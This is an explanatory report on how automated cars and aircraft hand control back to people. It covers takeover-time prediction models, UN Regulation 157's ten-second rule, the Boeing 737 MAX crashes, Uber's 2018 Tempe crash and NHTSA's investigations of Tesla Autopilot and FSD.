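With τ = 0.99, the loss weights each second of underestimation 99 times as heavily as a second of overestimation. Raising q slightly reduces the average loss as long as more than 1% of the times lie above q, so the best q is the 99th percentile.

Information about the driver is still valuable because it can narrow the distribution of takeover times. If knowing what the driver is doing reduced the standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time from 0.6 to 0.4, the median could stay at 4 seconds while the 99th percentile fell from 16 seconds to about 10. The average error in seconds doesn't directly measure this benefit.

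### Models that give a range, and how to check them

One variant of the San Diego model outputs three predictions with a probability for each. On validation data, the closest of the three was off by 0.66 seconds on average, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary model, but the one with the highest probability was off by 0.84. The variant therefore often produced a good prediction but didn't reliably give it the highest probability. Three well-spaced predictions will also sometimes include a close one by luck.

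Hwang used a hidden semi-Markov model, which can give a full distribution of the time a driver needs. The model assumes that after a request the driver passes through a fixed series of hidden stages. Each stage has its own distribution of durations and its own pattern of head movement, recorded by a headband sensor. The model estimates the current stage from the head movement, then adds the time left in that stage to the expected length of the remaining stages. If the driver has 0.3 seconds left in the second-to-last stage and the final stage usually lasts 0.7 seconds, the forecast is one second. The model updates the forecast as the sensor records new head movements.

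The spread of the total time also depends on the stages. If the two durations are independent, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.2 seconds, the total has a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.25 seconds, and a 95% range would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Researchers can check such ranges by counting how many held-out takeovers fall inside them, which should be about 95%. In Hwang's test, the ranges contained 86.7% of takeovers by drivers whose heads were still turned away when they acted, but only 59.7% of takeovers by drivers who were already facing the road. The average error was only 0.27 seconds, but the model's ranges were far too narrow. The test used the same 34 drivers as the training, so takeovers by new drivers would probably fall outside the ranges even more often.

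Part of the shortfall may come from the formula in the thesis, which adds one standard deviation for each remaining stage. In the example, it would give a range of 0.65 to 1.35 seconds, which holds about 84% of the time. This can't fully explain the 59.7%, because the formula should cover 68% even with a single stage left.

Hwang's results also depend on information a car wouldn't have when it requests a takeover. The thesis uses one model for drivers who look up before acting and another for those who don't, and sorts the takeovers by what the driver eventually did.

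If a model's predicted ranges are too narrow, engineers can widen them. They can divide each actual takeover time in a held-out set by the model's predicted 99th percentile, find the factor that covers 99% of cases, and multiply later predictions by it. The held-out set should contain only new drivers. Engineers should also check each activity separately, because overall coverage can look right even when the ranges are too wide for drivers who are chatting and too narrow for those who are reading.

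Estimating extreme percentiles takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of drivers exceed a stated limit, researchers need 299 independent test takeovers, all within the limit. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. The San Diego study, DeepTake, and the studies by Du and colleagues, Hwang, and Liang and colleagues have 3,851 usable takeovers in total. Most of these would have to be used for training, and repeated takeovers by the same driver aren't independent.

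### Newer models

Liang and colleagues asked whether a driver's state of mind predicts takeover time better than the driver's background. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times. After each takeover, they rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt, and the difference between the ratings was called perceived spare capacity. Thirteen characteristics, such as age, trust in the system and distance driven, explained about 1% of the variation in time between individual takeovers. Spare capacity alone explained 13%, and all of these measures together explained 14%.

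However, when the researchers averaged the takeover times at each level of spare capacity, a straight line explained 96% of the variation. Averages can fit this well because the differences between individual takeovers cancel out, but a car has to predict how long its current driver will need. For single takeovers, the full model reduces the typical error (the root mean square) only from about 1.31 to 1.21 seconds. The model can't yet forecast takeover times either, because drivers rated their spare capacity after the takeover, and a driver who has just struggled will naturally report little of it.

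In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict how well the first few seconds after a driver takes control will go. They cite evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. Their simulated driver misjudges distances, especially to faraway cars, reacts strongly to objects that grow quickly in view, and acts after a delay. The system keeps adjusting these human limits to match the real driver's behavior, then simulates what could happen next.

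In a test with 41 drivers, the adaptive model predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than models that did not adapt, and predicted them earlier. It can't help the car decide whether to request a takeover, because it relies on observing the driver's first actions. But it could let the car correct a bad steering movement, which would make a late or clumsy takeover less dangerous.

### When the driver expects the request

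All of these studies made requests far more often than a working Level 3 system should.

| Study | Setting | Takeover events per driver | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rangesh and colleagues | Road | About 15 | In about an hour |
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | Simulator | 45 | In about an hour |
| Du and colleagues | Simulator | 4 or 8 | After about 90 seconds of a memory task |
| Hwang | Simulator | 12 | Two to three minutes apart |
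| Liang and colleagues | Simulator | 9 | 30 to 60 seconds after automation starts |

A participant who has already had several requests expects another. On a real trip, a driver might go an hour without a request and largely forget that one could come. The San Diego study was less artificial because it used a real car on a real road, but its drivers also knew that alarms were coming. Some drivers only pretended to sleep, and they took over quickly.

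Simulators could also make people slower, since a crash there hurts nobody. Du and colleagues offered $20 to the ten participants who did best at the memory task, which gave everyone a reason to concentrate on it. So the typical response in a simulator could be faster or slower than on the road. The slowest responses are a bigger concern, because short experiments with alert volunteers leave out some of their causes.

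Suppose 99% of drivers follow the lognormal distribution above and 1% are asleep and never respond. The median barely changes, but the share of drivers who still haven't responded after 16 seconds rises from 1% to about 2%, and no time limit would be long enough to let 99.9% of drivers respond. A model trained only on drivers who were awake would not account for this, however accurate its predicted ranges were in the simulator.

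Data cleaning can also hide slow responses. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 takeovers in which the driver either acted before the request or forgot to press the button that activates manual control. That makes sense for studying ordinary response times, but forgetting the button in a real car would delay the takeover.

Cars that talk to their drivers would add another difference between the training data and real driving. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." A model trained on spontaneous glances might classify this one as a sign of understanding when the driver was only complying. Feng, who also worked on DeepTake, wants researchers to test models on new ways of prompting drivers as well as on new drivers. The request also takes up time and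 attention that the driver may need for the takeover.

Carmakers with Level 3 systems could check their forecasts on ordinary trips, since the car can record when it made each request and when the driver responded. If a car stops by itself after ten seconds without a response, the carmaker knows only that the driver needed more than ten seconds. It would still have to count that case, because the forecast has to cover such drivers.

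## Fixed assumptions about the human response: the ten-second rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond and requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't, so a carmaker can get approval without predicting takeover time. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would immediately correct an unwanted nose-down command, but the aircraft had no working fallback if they didn't. Two crews did not manage to correct it in time, and 346 people died.

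### What Regulation 157 requires

The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h. The system does all the driving until it needs to return control, which it does with a *transition demand*, the regulation's name for a takeover request. Several things can trigger one:

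- **A planned event**, such as the motorway exit at which the driver wants to leave. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.
- **An unplanned event**, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.
- **A failure** that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements. Here too, the demand must be immediate.
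- **The driver's behaviour**, such as unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, pressing a pedal or using the indicator.

The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow the car down but is not normally allowed to stop it.

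If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which could be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself, or its own lane if it can't.

At a constant speed, followed by braking at 4 m/s², the distances are:

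| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time to standstill | 14.2 s | 19.0 s |

At 130 km/h, the system therefore has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. Unplanned events may leave much less room. If the system detects a lorry's lost load 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, well before the ten seconds are over. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane without relying on the driver, at any speed at which it operates. In this example, steady braking of 3.3 m/s² would be enough. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary.

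### Checking that the driver is available

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check whether the driver could respond. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has seen at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it gives a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand.

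This is a crude forecast of whether the driver would take over in time. It should catch most sleeping drivers, but it may miss somebody absorbed in a text message, who still blinks and moves their head. It can also be slow, because a driver who falls asleep just after showing both signs may count as available for another 30 seconds. After a further 15 seconds of warning and ten seconds of transition demand, the car would start to stop 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep, having travelled almost 2 km at 130 km/h. The system is still driving during that time, so the delay is dangerous only if the system runs into trouble.

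The models in the previous section could improve this check. The regulation lets the system declare a driver unavailable at any time, so a carmaker could program it to do so whenever a model predicts a very slow response. But unless the car has a severe failure, it must still wait ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, even if it has correctly detected that the driver is unconscious.

### Why the stop matters more than the ten seconds

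In the previous section's example with 1% of drivers asleep, about 7.3% of drivers would not be in control after ten seconds, and no time limit, however long, would reduce this below 1%.

If the car starts to stop after ten seconds, and 99 out of 100 such stops end safely, the share of demands that end badly falls to 0.07%. A fairly reliable stop therefore improves safety far more than any extension of the deadline. Drivers can also still take over while the car is braking, which gives them up to nine more seconds at 130 km/h.

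When a car has a good fallback, the ten-second limit mainly affects how often it stops unnecessarily. A five-second limit would make many cars brake on the motorway just as their drivers were about to respond. A 30-second limit would prevent most of those stops, but the system would have to keep driving for longer in conditions it may not be able to handle.

A car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind, which is presumably why the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The fallback also depends on the car's hardware. After a severe failure the car may begin the manoeuvre at once, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet all the requirements. Carmakers install duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies to make a safe stop likely even then.

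### Level 3 cars in December 2026

That duplication is expensive. According to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series because too few customers bought the option, which cost about €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h on approved stretches of motorway. BMW's cheaper Level 2 assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to keep watching the road.

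Mercedes has also removed its system, Drive Pilot, from the new S-Class. Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany and was the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is developing a successor for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). A third company, Stellantis, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, difficult validation and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global (2026).

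Buyers in Germany and the United States therefore have few or no new Level 3 cars to choose from, though cars already on the road presumably keep the feature. None of the three companies is reported to have withdrawn because drivers failed to take over. But the need for a fallback contributed to the cost, and S&P Global points out that manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system is driving. A Level 2 car avoids much of this expense because its driver is always the fallback.

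The Chinese government approved two Level 3 models in December 2025. A Changan model can drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and a BAIC model can drive itself on certain fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system* (2026) describes these as approvals for sale, but a Changan executive quoted by AFPBB News in *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* (2026) said in February that ordinary consumers could not yet buy the cars. The executive is more likely to be right, though the cars may have gone on sale since. The ministry was working on a second batch of approvals in October, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

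More models may follow. Volkswagen aims to make its first Level 3 deliveries in China in the second half of 2027. On 2 December 2026, BYD announced a licence for tests at up to 120 km/h, but one of its managers expects customers to wait until about 2028 (Matta, *BYD gegen Mercedes*). General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). From July 2027, a Chinese standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether their drivers are ready to take over (Qazinform, *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*).

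### Newer rules on handover and liability

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving that also covers driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation relies on a *safety case*, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough. If that argument assumes that a person will take over, the manufacturer should have to support the assumption with evidence.

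Under the new framework, draft guidance from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), still lets some systems transfer control to a "fallback user", for example when road safety agents give instructions. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, wants regulators to define this person's role consistently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

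Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to make rules that set a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period, give another signal when it ends, and deal safely with the situation if the person has not responded. A fixed ten-second period might meet these requirements, but so might one that depends on what the driver is doing.

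Under the part of the Act on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a person in the driving seat while an authorised system drives is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously. This protection ends when the transition period ends. It applies again if the car then breaks the law because it fails to deal safely with the user's lack of response.

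The user is also protected if something the car did before the handover leads to an offence just after it, provided the user has since driven as well as a careful and competent driver would. A court could therefore have to decide how well such a driver would drive in the first seconds after taking control, when they may still be working out what is happening.

In a criminal case, a user who relies on the basic protection has to prove that the transition period had not ended. A user who blames the car's fallback only has to present enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If a car stops safely in a place where stopping is illegal, the exception for a failed fallback does not seem to apply, because the car dealt safely with the situation. But the Act does not automatically treat the car's behaviour as the user's doing, so the user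 may not be guilty anyway. The section that defines a user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act passed in May 2024.

### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and did not learn. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes these rules in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS could act when the pilots were flying without the autopilot and had retracted the flaps. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

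MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading remained high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. It also assumed they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser. The NTSB report does not specify how many seconds "immediate" means.

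These assumptions affected how safe the design had to be. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". A hazard's classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. An optimistic assumption about how pilots would respond could therefore justify a less robust system, which would then depend more on that response.

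Boeing checked the assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. It moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that the fault would trigger. The test showed only how pilots respond to a runaway stabiliser when little else seems to be wrong.

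### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings may be about to lose lift. The airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

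The pilots countered MCAS with their trim switches, and it activated again. After they briefly extended the flaps and retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A crew that reliably corrects a single command may still fail when the commands repeat. If the crew had a 99% chance of fully correcting each command, independently of the others, its chance of correcting 20 in a row would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. One incomplete correction need not be fatal, but the chance of error probably rises as the crew gets tired and the warnings continue.

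A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several commands before they noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim. The captain then switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. So a crew could recover, but this one took longer to respond than Boeing had assumed.

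On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right one. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS command and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them to turn off the electric trim. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

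About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs by the pilots, which suggests the electric trim was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. The crew had found an important part of the correct procedure, so measuring whether pilots *recognise* the fault would have missed much of the danger.

The NTSB's chairman said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The board, which did not set out to judge the pilots, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect their response.

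### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of the 737 MAX and other airliners to reassess their assumptions about how pilots respond, taking into account all the warnings a fault could set off. It also wanted the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and then revise its rules and guidance to require those methods. Finally, it proposed cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several warnings sound at once.

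Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews prioritize. Congress later exempted the 737 MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing make safety improvements.

The FAA's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree too much. The sensors differed by about 20° on one flight and 59° on the other, so this check would have prevented the nose-down commands on both. The revised MCAS also normally acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

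The assumption in Regulation 157 that drivers will take over within ten seconds is fairly generous, but safety does not depend on every driver doing so. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond faster, and its original design depended on it. The pilots were better trained than drivers, but they had to diagnose a confusing fault. A car needs duplicate hardware and somewhere safe to stop before it can do without the driver. MCAS only had to stay inactive when the sensors disagreed, because the pilots were already flying by hand.

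## Relying on a driver who has stopped watching: Uber's 2018 crash and the Tesla investigations

Regulation 157 requires a car to stop by itself if nobody takes over. Many automated vehicles have no such backup and depend on a person who may have watched the system drive well for hours. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking down towards her phone. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but alerted the operator only in the last 0.2 seconds. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has since investigated a similar problem in Teslas, where a driver assistance system that rarely needs correcting gives the driver little reason to keep watching.

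### Tempe, second by second

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached the woman at 44 mph (71 km/h). She was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, away from any crosswalk.

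| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman about 107 metres ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
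| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0 | | The car hits the woman at about 39 mph |

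The software tracked the woman until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Every time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting. Uber added this pause because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

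Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. It was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph), so stopping in time would have taken steady braking of 19.3²/(2 × 22), or about 8.5 m/s². That was above the software's limit of 7 m/s² but slightly below the 9 m/s² that the car could reach on that road. Constant braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate and had only 1.2. Removing the pause while keeping both limits would therefore have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

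An alert at the start of the pause would not have helped much either, since the operator looked up 0.2 seconds later. A useful warning had to come before the software detected the emergency. The changing labels might have provided one, much as unstable plans often preceded disengagements in the Munich data. But labels may also change often for harmless objects, and a single crash can't show how many false alarms such a warning would cause.

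The Volvo's own safety system might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did not respond, it avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched this system off during automated driving because Uber's radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

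The operator was the remaining safeguard. The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and although a camera filmed the operator, supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, without incident, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash.

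The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the pause, let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and kept Volvo's safety system on. It also brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. These cameras can work even when the driving software has missed a hazard, because they don't have to detect it themselves.

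### Complying with warnings and relying on silence

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Human-factors researchers call acting when a warning sounds *compliance*, as distinct from *reliance*, which is treating silence as a sign that all is well. A test that measured only how quickly she answered alerts would have made her look like a dependable fallback.

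False alarms tend to make people comply less with warnings, because they learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. People rely more on a system that rarely misses a danger, so they are more likely to overlook the few dangers it does miss.

Suppose drivers without a warning system miss 10 of every 100 dangerous moments. A new system warns them of 95, and they respond every time. If they kept watching as carefully as before, they would miss 10% of the other five, or 0.5. If they come to rely on the system and miss 80% of those five, they miss four. The total still falls from 10 to four, but drivers are now eight times as likely to miss a danger that comes without a warning.

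If drivers relied just as much on a system that catches only 80 of the 100 dangers, they would miss 16, more than with no system at all. Drivers can't easily learn from experience which of the two systems they have. After five dangerous moments, about a third of drivers with the weaker system would never have seen it miss one (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

### What experiments on complacency found

*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked 24 people to track a target and manage fuel by hand on a computer while an automated system checked for engine faults, and to step in when the system missed one. They caught about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the engine caught failures very well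 under both conditions.

These results suggest that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. A driver with nothing else to do might monitor well for a while, but a reliable car makes it tempting to find something else to do. The laboratory automation also failed far more often than a good driving system does, so the 33% can't be applied directly to a car. According to the NTSB, research has found that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so that figure may well be too optimistic.

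A driver who is watching the road may still fail to take over in time. In 2018, Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that had been driving itself reliably. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object, some apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checked only where they were looking would have classified them as attentive.

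In a field trial published in 2021, Reagan and colleagues followed 20 volunteers who drove cars with assistance systems for about four weeks. The drivers whose car also helped with steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end as at the beginning. The sample was small, and the drivers may have become used to being filmed. But the study suggests that drivers' behaviour in their first hour with a system is a poor guide to their behaviour a month later, and many studies of takeover time cover only that first hour.

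### Ten times fewer failures, the same harm

A driver's declining attention can cancel out an improvement in the software. As a rough model,

harm rate = system failure rate × chance that the person misses the failure.

Here a failure is a moment when the person needs to step in. The formula assumes that every missed failure causes harm, but the comparisons below stay the same if luck prevents a fixed share of the crashes.

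| Per 100,000 miles | Failures | Chance of a miss | Harmful failures | Successful takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Ten times fewer failures, same attention | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Ten times fewer failures, attention fades | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Twenty times fewer failures, nobody watches | 5 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| A hundred times fewer failures, nobody watches | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

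In the third row, the software is ten times better, but the harm is unchanged. As with the relaxed drivers in the section on takeover records, the system would look much improved in the log, because successful takeovers fall from 95 to five.

Drivers can't miss more than 100% of failures, so fading attention can cancel only a limited improvement in the system. If drivers start by missing 5% of failures, making failures more than 20 times rarer reduces harm even if everyone stops watching. If they start by missing only 2%, failures have to become more than 50 times rarer. Systems are therefore most likely to disappoint when they are good enough that people stop watching but still fail too often to drive unsupervised.

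These miss rates are invented, and nobody has a good measurement of how quickly they rise as a driving system improves. The table also shows why monitoring the driver can be worthwhile. If a gaze alert reduced the chance of a miss in the third row from 50% to 10%, harm would fall from five to one with no change to the driving software.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes at emergency scenes. When it upgraded the investigation in 2022, NHTSA asked whether Autopilot might be "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision".

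The early evidence suggested that Tesla was monitoring the wrong sign of attention, hands on the wheel. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that the emergency scenes were visible on video for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes, the data indicated that drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of those cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision.

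NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
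| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA could also determine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82%, they did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. This figure isn't the miss rate in the formula above, because a driver who brakes in time usually has no crash for NHTSA to review. To calculate the miss rate, investigators would also need to know how often drivers faced similar hazards and avoided them.

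In some of the crashes, the driver seems not to have noticed taking over. In 55 cases from the more detailed part of the review, a push on the wheel appears to have cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of these cars crashed less than five seconds later. A log would record an override by the driver, although the driver may have thought the car was still steering. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting manual steering and then switching off, because this can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Other companies' systems that it tested paused lane centering and then resumed it.

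Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, accepting in the recall filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in some circumstances for a system that requires constant supervision. Its software update made the warnings more prominent and, Teslarati reports, suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and immediately opened a new one into whether the recall had worked.

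On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on, so the crash can't yet be used as evidence about Full Self-Driving.

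### Can the car tell when it can't see?

In October 2024, NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's software can detect when it needs the driver's help. FSD (Supervised) relies on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view of the road. Tesla's "degradation detection" system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

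The analysis follows nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In several of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA believes the count may omit other crashes because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for them.

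Degradation detection predicts whether the system will need help by estimating, from the current camera images, whether the software is likely to miss something important in the next few seconds. This is harder than reporting low confidence in a detected object. If glare completely hides a stopped car, the software detects no object to be unsure about and may register an empty road. Degradation detection then has to rely on indirect signs, such as a washed-out patch in the image.

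The forecast must also come early enough for the driver to act on it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and dust hides a stationary car 150 metres ahead. The driver needs two seconds to respond to a warning, during which the car covers 60 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 30²/(2 × 7), or about 64 metres. The warning must therefore come at least 124 metres before the stationary car, which leaves the system less than a second to detect that its view is blocked.

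NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the timing of each part of this sequence: the time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, the time until the driver gets an alert, and the time from the alert to any disengagement. It also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. The regulator could use these figures to judge the system as a predictor.

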